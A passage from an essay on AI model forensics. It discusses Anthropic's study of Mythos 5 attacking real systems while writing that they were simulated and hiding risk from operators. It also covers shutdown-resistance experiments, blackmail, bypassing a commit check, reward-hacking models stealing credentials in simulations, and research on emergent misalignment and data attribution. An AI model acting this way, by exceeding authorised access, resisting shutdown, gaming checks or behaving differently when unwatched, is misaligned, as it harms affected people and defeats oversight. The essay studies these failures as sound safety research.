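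This is awkward for the July diagnosis, since the model was most willing to acknowledge the danger around the time it chose the plan. The later decline ran against the evidence, which kept accumulating. The share then jumped to about 40% after the software compacted the record for the second time, replacing the long history with a shorter version. Compaction supplies no new facts about the internet, so the jump suggests that the history itself had been holding the acknowledgements down. (The first compaction had no such effect, and I don't know why.)

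The replies also depended on who was supposed to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of replies to the ordinary question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some risk, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of those cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

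Opus 4.7 gave a different pair of contradictory answers. It agreed 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and 75% of the time it claimed to have authorisation. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover them. The follow-up question may have revealed something the model had ignored, or it may have prompted a thought the model had never had. Follow-up answers show what a model can conclude when somebody raises the issue, which can differ from what guided its actions.

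A self-report therefore needs its own node in the graph, with arrows from the weights, the context, the wording of the question and the supposed reader. A self-report can also have effects. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through a monitor, a model that reviews sessions afterwards for dangerous acts. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The claims about a simulation would have helped the attack escape notice even if they had not helped cause it.

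### Editing the record and running it again

Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in the record of an earlier run, often after editing that record, to see how often it acts the same way. It doesn't rely on the model's account of its own behaviour, and because the investigator makes the change, it comes closer than the other methods to an intervention in Woodward's sense.

Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the package. The researchers edited or added a preceding step to make the surroundings look more clearly real or simulated, then let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% with the realistic details, but the rate of actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. At action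 58, that rate stayed between roughly 74% and 89% whatever the details suggested.

A single line in the record, stating that the system was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, then changed the result. The model never continued along its original route to publishing the package, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

Evidence of realism thus seems to have little effect until it passes a threshold, and then a large one. An analyst who tested only the realistic details would conclude that the model did not care whether its surroundings were real, and one who tested only the unambiguous line would conclude that an honest mistake explained the whole attack. Testing all the values shows that the model avoids targets it knows to be real but will act despite a substantial chance of harming someone. The 22% also suggests that the wish to finish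 the task persisted after the correction.

The other two models responded to different edits:

| Model and what the researchers measured | Edit to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research model: stops attacking within 10 actions | None | 5.5% |
| | Real company's name replaced with a fictitious one | 0% |
| | Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| | Reasoning begins by asserting that the internet is simulated | 0% |
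| | Reasoning begins by asserting that the situation is real | 100% |
| Opus 4.7: acts against the real company's system | None | 69% |
| | Added record showing that the business is years old | 67% |
| | Added banner stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| | Added operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Permission was what mattered for Opus 4.7, as one would expect of a model that had already written that its target was real. The written belief made a large difference for the research model. But even the neutral opening seems to have had some effect, so part of any change may come from inserting any text into the model's reasoning.

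The 5.5% stopping rate also undercut an encouraging finding. In July, Anthropic had noted that only its most recent model stopped unprompted, and that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. The replays suggest that the model stopped by luck. They cannot determine how much luck was involved, because that depends on whether every run has the same chance of stopping or only a few runs ever stop. If every further block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. If only the same few runs ever stopped, more than 90% might never stop.

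Replays are also limited because they leave the record before the chosen point unchanged. At action 67, Mythos 5 had 66 earlier actions in its context, and Anthropic accepts that some of the misbehaviour in its replays may continue what was already there. The company also used language models to classify most of the outputs, and it trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

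### Momentum

The model's own earlier steps are also a possible cause. To test this, Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the number of model turns between the reminder and the point of resampling.

| Turns after the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

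Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The model follows an instruction it has just read, but a few turns of its own activity can override that instruction.

The model presumably wrote the three recorded turns without any reminder, so the edited record behind the 40% figure shows it receiving an instruction and then ignoring it three times. In a live session, nine runs out of ten would have stopped straight away, and few would ever have reached that state. The figures therefore measure how much a model's own conduct weakens an instruction, and provide little evidence of how long a reminder would last in practice. Distance may also contribute, since any text may have less influence once other text follows it. Filling the gap with harmless turns instead would separate the two explanations.

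Either way, each step's effect on the next matters when choosing a repair. In a session of a thousand actions, stating the scope once at the start might have little effect by the end, or it might prevent the first bad step and the later ones it would have led to. Replays that begin halfway through the session can't show which would happen.

Whether the model could leave the task also mattered. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. From the later point when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. A fault in the harness blocked the command, and the model tried seven more times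 before it finished. An investigator who looked only at the model's reasoning could miss this cause.

### Does the explanation hold in other environments?

Mythos 5 also misbehaved without the misconfiguration and the false statement in the prompt, so they can't explain everything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave it a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic replayed the record of one of these runs from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, against 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Since the context was the same,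 the difference must come from the weights.

Kumari also reports AISI's finding that the model kept attempting attacks after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. In the PyPI replays, however, one unambiguous line was enough to end the original plan. Telling the model the truth therefore does not work consistently, so a developer could not rely on it as a fix.

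Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to watch whole sessions from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that something around it was fake. This was true, because the environment was a simulation and an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The runs can rank the models roughly, but a true belief cannot be evidence of the biased reasoning that the investigators wanted to study. Anthropic warns in other work that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones.

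### Reading internal activations

Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, might show whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it did not write down. Anthropic examined them with the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles the typical activation before a given word, and a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a paragraph of text.

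The template lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. The autoencoder produced readings like "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model referred to a simulation. Its readings also described 103 of 2,430 reassuring answers to follow-up questions (4%) as rationalisations.

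Anthropic regards this evidence as weak, and that seems right. An autoencoder can produce false descriptions. The phrase "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was safe to continue. To interpret the 19%, researchers would want to know how often the tool produces the same reading when a model really is in a simulation. Even an accurate reading would show only that some representation of "real" was present, not that it affected the next action. To test that, researchers would have to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changed.

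### Shutdown resistance and ambiguous instructions

The wording of the prompt was central to a disagreement over an earlier case. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the setting and varied its instructions in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

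The model, at first Gemini 2.5 Pro, solves maths problems and runs a command to get each new one. On the third request it learns that running the command again will shut down its machine, which would prevent it from submitting its answers. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted a model as compliant only if it ran the command on its next turn.

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
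| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown instruction takes precedence over all others | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes of each of the last three versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance, but they acknowledge that it might return in a modified environment. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

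The experiments are good evidence against a strong survival drive, because the threat of replacement should have brought one out, but weaker evidence that ambiguity is the whole explanation. The resistance needed a task to finish, a shutdown that got in the way, and doubt about which instruction took priority, and removing any of these would end it. As with the invented faulty reward and the ambiguous instruction, showing that one cause is necessary does not make the others irrelevant. A commenter on the post objects along roughly these lines, arguing that a clear instruction can override a model's reasoning that staying on helps it finish, so obeying the instruction does not show that the reasoning was absent. One of the researchers replied that this narrow reasoning about a particular task explains the results, and that a general tendency to preserve itself is possible but adds nothing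 to the explanation. They seem to agree about the causal graph of this experiment, but they disagree about what it predicts for more capable models on longer tasks, and changing the prompt in one environment cannot settle that.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found that Gemini sometimes wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. It did so in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without an advance warning, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant episodes with one. Suspicion of a test is therefore another candidate cause, but these figures cannot confirm it because they do not include how often the model wrote the same thing and complied.

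The clarified wording did not work for every model. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Palisade found that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after one attempt to clarify the instruction, and 2% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Most of the other twelve models showed little resistance. Ambiguity is a strong and easily removed cause of shutdown resistance in the models DeepMind tested, but a less consistent cause across models generally.

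### Are the explanations usually benign?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay, cites the shutdown study as one of ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. The essay proposes "model forensics", the scientific investigation of why a model took a harmful or suspicious action. It distinguishes a mistake, where the model causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where the model knowingly violates the user's intent. If a confused agent deletes the code that monitors it, a simple filter on destructive commands may be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would find a way round the filter.

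In one of the ten cases, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after somebody planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. It took the material for a kind of attack that it had been trained to ignore. In another case, removing an instruction that told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider threats to its own goals cut its rate of blackmail from 86% to 18%.

The essay claims that closer study has largely surfaced benign explanations. Its ten cases support this, but the authors chose them to make that point, and they use "benign" broadly. In one case, an earlier Claude model's eagerness to finish its task outweighed its concern about risk, which is close to what Anthropic now calls recklessness in Mythos 5. The 18% rate of blackmail without the offending instruction also needs explaining.

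In the PyPI incident, by contrast, Anthropic began with a benign explanation and moved to a more worrying one as it investigated further. The incident also does not fit easily into the essay's two categories, which depend on what the model knew. Mythos 5 acknowledged the risk when asked at around action 70, later denied it, and wrote throughout that nothing was real. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. This dispute may matter less for choosing a repair, because the experiments already show that an unambiguous fact, a recent reminder or an easy exit can stop the behaviour in some circumstances, and that moderate doubt does not.

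Where knowledge does matter, investigators can test what each hypothesis predicts. The essay describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change, but a check blocked the commit because of many old errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. If it disliked the work, it should cheat less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes recommend leaving the errors alone when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers then let it choose how broad a review its work would get. A model hiding its shortcut should prefer a narrow review, but Kimi showed no such preference.

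The essay tentatively concludes that the laziness was real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment. Kimi may have suspected a test, or not understood the choice of review. A successful prediction usually supports a hypothesis more than a failed one counts against it, because a badly built experiment can also make a prediction fail.

Edits to the environment can also fail Woodward's conditions for an intervention, or miss a cause that matters only in combination with another. The essay recommends using several lines of evidence with different weaknesses. Anthropic's September diagnosis has this kind of support, since the isolated copies, the edited records and the changing answers have mostly different flaws. The diagnosis does not explain where the bias came from, and the company's search of its training records found no single root cause.

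All of these tests require the logs and file states that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep. Even with those records, outside services that the model used may have changed since. In its longer replays, Anthropic had a Claude model invent the tool outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats randomness in a model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Replays can estimate how often a model acts a certain way, but they cannot recover the random draw that led to a single act.

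## Testing causes in training

Anthropic's replays kept the weights of Mythos 5 fixed, so they could show how the model treated evidence about its surroundings but not how it came to treat evidence that way. Finding that out requires comparing models trained differently.

Researchers have four main ways to test whether something in training caused a behaviour. They can follow the behaviour through the checkpoints of one training run, which are saved copies of the model's weights. They can run a fork experiment, which trains two versions from the same checkpoint with one difference. They can train a model on the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour appears. Or they can use a formula to estimate how much each training example contributed, without retraining.

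### Following a behaviour through a run

Anthropic used checkpoints to search for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It built twelve simulated scenarios that tempt a model to argue its way around a rule, ran each five times, and had another model grade the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its RL and 1.9 by the middle, so training after that early point reduced the habit.

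Anthropic also searched the training itself, using a classifier to flag episodes (single attempts at a training task) in which the model recognised a constraint and then talked itself out of following it. The classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in RL, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model had reasoned that the tests would not check the rule it was breaking. Because the rate did not rise, Anthropic thinks its environments do not directly reward biased reasoning. It found no single root cause.

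A fall in the share of flagged episodes is only weak evidence that the model has become less likely to rationalise when blocked, because the share also depends on how often tasks block it. To use invented numbers, if 20% of early episodes hit a block and the model rationalised in 17% of those, the flagged share would be 3.4%. If a more skilled model later hit a block in only 8% of episodes but rationalised in 25% of those, the share would fall to 2.0%, even though the rate of rationalising when blocked had risen by almost half. A better test would compare flagged and unflagged attempts at the same task. If the flagged attempts score higher, RL is strengthening the habit, even if the flagged share is falling.

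The mild habit seen in training may also differ from the one in the incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took a reckless or dishonest step and excused it by saying that the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes came from flawed computer-use tasks that had no legitimate solution. The websites in them were mock-ups, so the model was right that the setting was simulated. Within such tasks, the rate was 0.65% early in Mythos 5's RL and 0.14% late. Opus 5 had a higher rate late in RL (0.21%) but scored much better on the twelve scenarios. At least for these two models, the habit's frequency in training did not predict how strongly the finished model would show it.

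Checkpoints are more useful for dating a change. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that the Mythos Preview model was writing notes to "the reviewer" during RL, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Some training prompts did, and the model had carried the habit over to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The dates narrowed the search to what the model had trained on in those three days.

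When several things change during the same period of training, timing alone cannot show which of them caused a behaviour. For example, OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. A model might learn this from particular graders, or it might become capable enough to notice that it is being graded.

Control runs help test a suspected cause. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B with RL on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. Misaligned behaviour in unrelated tests rose when the cheating began, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. However, the researchers had not assigned those runs to stay honest, so whatever kept the model from cheating might also have kept it well behaved.

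Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute used a stronger control in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by repeating the same RL with the cheats disabled. In one small model, even the control run drifted slightly towards misalignment, so some of the rise in the cheating runs would probably have happened anyway.

Checkpoint curves can also go flat because the model has stopped learning. Jose and Stastny's RL method learns from differences between the scores of several attempts at a problem. Once the model cheated successfully on every attempt, the scores no longer differed and the weights stopped changing. Misalignment levelled off at the same point, so the plateau is not evidence of what further training on cheating would do.

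### Fork experiments

In a fork experiment, the developer deliberately creates two sibling models that share everything up to a chosen checkpoint, then compares them.

Anthropic forked Mythos 5 midway through RL. One branch received the training that produced the released model. The other trained on a broader set of "alignment environments", which are tasks meant to teach a model where to stop. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes an ordinary task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The average score on the twelve scenarios was 5.2 at the fork point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the branch with the broader set of alignment environments.

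Whether the released training caused biased reasoning depends on what one compares it with:

| Released model (4.1) compared with | Difference | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint at the fork point (5.2) | 1.1 lower | The released training reduced biased reasoning |
| The branch with more alignment environments (2.8) | 1.3 higher | The choice of training left more biased reasoning than necessary |
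| Mythos 5.1 (about 1.6) | 2.5 higher | Something in the two models' training matters, but many things differ |

A developer could truthfully report that training had improved the model after making only the first comparison, or that the choice of environments had made it worse after making only the second. In a causal graph, the variable for training after the fork therefore needs at least three values: none, the released mix and the broader mix. The score of 5.2 has causes from before the fork that neither branch can reveal. To look for them, Anthropic would have to fork an earlier checkpoint and vary something there.

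The drop to 2.8 may be partly due to the similarity between training and test. The alignment environments reward a model for giving up when it meets an obstacle, and the test scenarios tempt it to push past one. A model could learn to stop at obstacles without weighing evidence any more fairly. Testing how the two branches weigh evidence in a setting with no obstacle would help to show whether training changed more than their response to obstacles.

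Chance in training is another worry, because the same recipe can produce noticeably different models. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B twice with different random seeds, after giving it documents about the cheats. In a test where the model could frame a colleague for misconduct to expand its own role, one run did so 65% of the time and the other 39%. Anthropic's comparison has one trained model on each branch, so the spread of its scores across scenarios doesn't measure this variation. Jose and Stastny trained four or five models per condition. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the smallest p-value their test can give for groups of that size is 0.008. No such test is possible for Anthropic's comparison, which has only one run on each side.

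It is also hard to fork a training run so that the branches differ in only one way. Adding environments to one branch means training it for longer or removing something else, which introduces a second difference.

### The environments Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had already made a similar comparison before releasing Mythos 5. It trained two versions of the model, one with early forms of some alignment environments and one without them. The second version's rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

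The company had doubts about the early environments, with weak evidence that they made the model lazy and little evidence that they would help. Its alignment tests showed a small decline in version two, within the variation it had seen between runs. Employees found version two much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

It now thinks the removal was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned. It also no longer believes the environments were particularly responsible for laziness.

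The fork partly supports this, since it shows that a broad set of alignment environments can reduce biased reasoning in this model. But the environments that Anthropic dropped were earlier and fewer, and may have had less effect. The two versions also differed in how they rewarded questions. A model that is penalised for asking questions might well learn to resolve doubts itself in whatever way lets it continue, which is close to the behaviour in the PyPI incident.

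Comparing four versions, with and without the early environments and with and without the penalty on questions, would separate these effects. Running the twelve scenarios on version one would be an easier first step. If it scored about 4, like the released model, neither change would look important. If it scored much lower, at least one of them would matter, and the four-way comparison would be worth running.

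People may still call the missing environments "the cause", much as they would blame the assigned doctor and not the other 99. No model trains on every environment that might have helped it, but developers had built these, used them to train one version and removed them for the next.

### Training a model on the suspected cause

Anthropic's leading suspected cause of its models' wider misbehaviour was reward hacking, which means getting a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. To test this, it trained an Opus model on 80 of its own RL environments that it knew to be hackable, because either a model had cheated in them during a real training run or a quality review had found that cheating was possible. Anthropic regards the result as a rough guide to what might have happened without its efforts to prevent cheating.

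The company then put this model through simulated security tests in which another language model generated every tool output. One simulation copied parts of an attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. The task had no honest solution, so the model could get the answer only by taking over an internal system, uploading a malicious dataset to the simulated site and using a stolen credential to read private data. The model trained to cheat did this in 38% of runs (error bar roughly 26% to 52%), while eight production models never did. The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorised attack in any of the simulations.

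The model trained to cheat behaved well in tests without an obvious grader. Its written reasoning during the attacks focused on getting a high score, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

This is strong evidence that training of this kind can produce such attacks. The comparison with the starting checkpoint measures the effect of all the added RL, so it does not isolate the effect of the cheating. Isolating that effect would require a control branch trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, as Golechha and colleagues' control runs did on a smaller scale.

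Showing that cheating did produce the behaviour of Mythos 5 would also require evidence that its training included enough hackable environments and that the model would have behaved better without them. There is some evidence for the first condition. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It repaired these before using them again. It also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. But training on a mixture with some flawed environments exposes a model to much less cheating than training on 80 environments that the company picked because they were hackable.

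To test the second condition, somebody would have to retrain Mythos 5 without the hackable environments. Without retraining, an investigator can still compare its misbehaviour with that of the model trained to cheat, and the two match poorly. Mythos 5 was one of the eight production models that never carried out the Hugging Face attack. In another simulation, the model trained to cheat attacked outside systems even after describing them as real, whereas a single unambiguous line made Mythos 5 drop its plan to publish its package. Cheating may still have made Mythos 5 more reckless, but on this evidence it does not explain the particular way the model argued that nothing around it was real.

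Anthropic suspects that the incidents were at least partly related to flawed environments, and it does not believe that cheating was the sole cause.

### Why other teams got different results

Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov reported a quite different result in June 2026. They trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both learned to cheat, and they also cheated more often than before training in some environments they had never seen. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and it learned to replace the command shell with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models' scores stayed close to zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training.

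The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment. Partway through training, they added a prompt saying that cheating was evil and that the model must never do it. The reward dipped, then recovered as the model went back to cheating, and results on the tests of wider misbehaviour barely changed.

Fine-tuning on insecure code makes both models broadly misaligned, so something about this training, or about how RL differs from fine-tuning on fixed examples, must explain the null result. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models learned a set of tricks instead of a general disposition. They also admit that their RL may have been too weak or too narrow, since nearly all the tasks were software engineering.

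This partly agrees with Anthropic's experiment, in which the model also looked aligned when there was no grader. The large difference is that Anthropic's model would break into systems during long, difficult tasks with a score at stake. Running the Hugging Face simulation on the two open-weight models would show whether they do the same.

Golechha and colleagues' results fall in between. Their models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but misalignment varied greatly with the model, the seed and the test. Some runs used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original outputs. With a high penalty, models tended to cheat while writing reasoning that described an honest solution, and they showed less misalignment. The researchers have not run enough seeds to be sure of this, but a graph with a single arrow from cheating to misalignment would leave out the penalty.

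Published studies may overstate how often teaching a model to cheat makes it broadly misaligned. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's work says that several private attempts to produce this effect through RL failed and were never published.

### The same cheating under a different description

The best evidence on what models learn from cheating comes from an experiment that changed how the training prompt described it. In a November 2025 paper on natural emergent misalignment, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When a system prompt during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

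Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama and added a condition. Before any RL, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning, and it approved more of its own cheating. They then trained it with the same RL and no special prompt. Each score below is the average of ten measures of misalignment, and higher scores are worse.

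| Training | Does the model cheat? | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| RL with the cheats patched | No | Low |
| Hackable RL, ordinary prompt | Yes, almost always | 0.25–0.36 in different runs |
| Hackable RL, prompt calls cheating acceptable | Yes | About as low as in models that never cheated |
| Favourable documents first, then hackable RL | Yes, almost always | 0.37–0.55 in different runs |

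The effect needs both the cheating and the prompt, as with the invented faulty reward and ambiguous instruction. The model cheats in the last three rows but ends up well behaved in one of them, so cheating cannot be the whole cause. An ordinary prompt cannot be the whole cause either, because it does no such harm when the cheats are patched. A better variable for these models is "reward for an act that the training prompt does not present as acceptable".

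The documents led the model to speak more favourably of cheating, but its misalignment got worse. This is evidence against the view that the model's opinion of cheating is what matters, at least if we judge that opinion by what the model says. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents added a surface belief without breaking an older link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining.

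They also tested whether such documents can affect later learning at all. Another set of about 19,000 documents described models that cheat as preferring consequentialist answers, which judge an act by its results. The model gave more such answers after RL taught it to cheat. So the documents could create a new link, but a moderate amount of text failed to undo an established one.

A simple version of the persona model has difficulty explaining this result. If a training example teaches a model what sort of character it is, and the documents have redefined cheating as helpful, then learning to cheat should no longer suggest a bad character. The behavioral selection model explains the result more easily, because the documents put no instruction into the training prompt that a pattern of following instructions could act on. A defender of the persona model could reply, as Jose and Stastny in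 effect do, that the documents never changed the deeper association between cheating and bad character. Testing that reply would require measuring the association without relying on what the model says.

Reframing does not always work. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from it. An earlier Anthropic study found that the effect of inoculation prompts sometimes weakened with longer training.

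Whether training appears to cause misbehaviour also depends on the prompts used to test for it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad examples, such as insecure code or obvious lies, with training prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. Mixing in harmless data had a similar effect. When 20% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string.

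Changing the description may therefore confine the misbehaviour to certain contexts without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found less of this effect when the model wrote its own training examples, as it does in RL, though they did not test RL itself. A causal graph of the reframing experiment should have separate outcomes for ordinary prompts and for prompts that resemble training. With only the first outcome, the new wording would seem to have removed the misbehaviour entirely.

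### Tracing behaviour to single examples

The experiments so far changed whole categories of training. A developer may instead want to know which individual examples taught a model something. The direct test is to remove one example, train again and compare the two models. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test for 50 examples on a small model, GPT-2. For each of 50 random seeds, its researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models with a different example missing from each, which made 2,550 models in total.

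Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. For a training example z and a test question q, the influence is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on the training example z, lists how quickly that loss changes as each weight changes. ∇L(q) is the same list for the test question q. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on q would have risen if the developer had left z out.

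For example, suppose a model has one weight θ, which is its prediction of a number. The loss on an example x is (x − θ)²/2, and training on 100 numbers has set θ to their average, 3. One of the numbers is 6, and the correct answer to the test question is 7. The gradients are 3 − 6 = −3 for the training example and 3 − 7 = −4 for the test question, and H is 1. The influence is therefore 12, so the predicted rise in test loss from removing the 6 is 12/100 = 0.120. Actually removing it changes the average to 2.970 and raises the test loss by 0.122.

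Language models lack the properties that make this example tidy. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulties. The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely reach. The usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. The effect of removing one example can easily be lost in the randomness of training, and removing examples one at a time can miss what a group does together. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, since it has a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. Researchers replace it with approximations such as K-FAC and TrackStar.

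Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well the approximations work. They trained small models with and without the examples of a grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test questions that only the model with those examples got right. They then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern or fact. The best methods reached 86% for one grammatical pattern ("there are few cars") and up to 51% for two others. For reflexives such as "himself", they reached 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the best methods reached 35% with one training corpus and 26% with another.

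Many of the sentences that failed this check were still relevant. For a fact about Paris and France, the highest-ranked sentences often mentioned only one of the two, which may help a model learn to connect them. The results come from models far smaller than those people use, and from one training run per setting. Earlier results from larger models were not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which the documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in 30–55% of cases.

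Finding the training documents that taught a model a fact is harder when many documents repeat it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test question reduced its success to almost zero.

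Part of the trouble is the usual loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the gradient of this loss equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds. A model that has learned a fact well may predict the key token with p = 0.99, which makes the first gradient a hundredth the size of the second. The most informative token in the document then contributes almost nothing, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it further. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds instead and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

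Repetition causes another problem that no adjustment to the formula removes. When 50 documents teach the same fact, each can look unimportant on its own, as a gene with a backup can, so an investigator has to ask about the whole group.

RL adds another complication because the model generates its own training examples. Removing one early attempt would change the weights and therefore every later attempt, but the formula treats the rest of the training data as fixed.

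Influence scores are better for choosing candidate causes than for proving them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several studies have found only a weak match between the scores and the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data. The scores can still help trace causes further back. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a system that finds the influential examples, then uses data-processing records to trace how each one reached its present form.

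Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, combined such a ranking with retraining. They studied OLMo 2, an open model that complied with some dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. They ranked its preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better) by how closely each pair's effect on the model's internal activations resembled the bad behaviour. Removing the highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping which answer was marked as better reduced it by 78%. These reductions after retraining show that the pairs were a cause. The 37% that remained after the removal may come from pairs lower in the ranking or from an earlier stage of training.

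## A worked example: how OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit

OpenAI used most of these kinds of evidence, apart from retraining, to find the source of a harmless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. *Where the goblins came from*, which OpenAI published on 29 April 2026, describes the search. The investigators started with a word count and eventually traced a chain of causes back through the training of more than one model. Each cause they added changed what the company should fix.

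### From a word count to one personality

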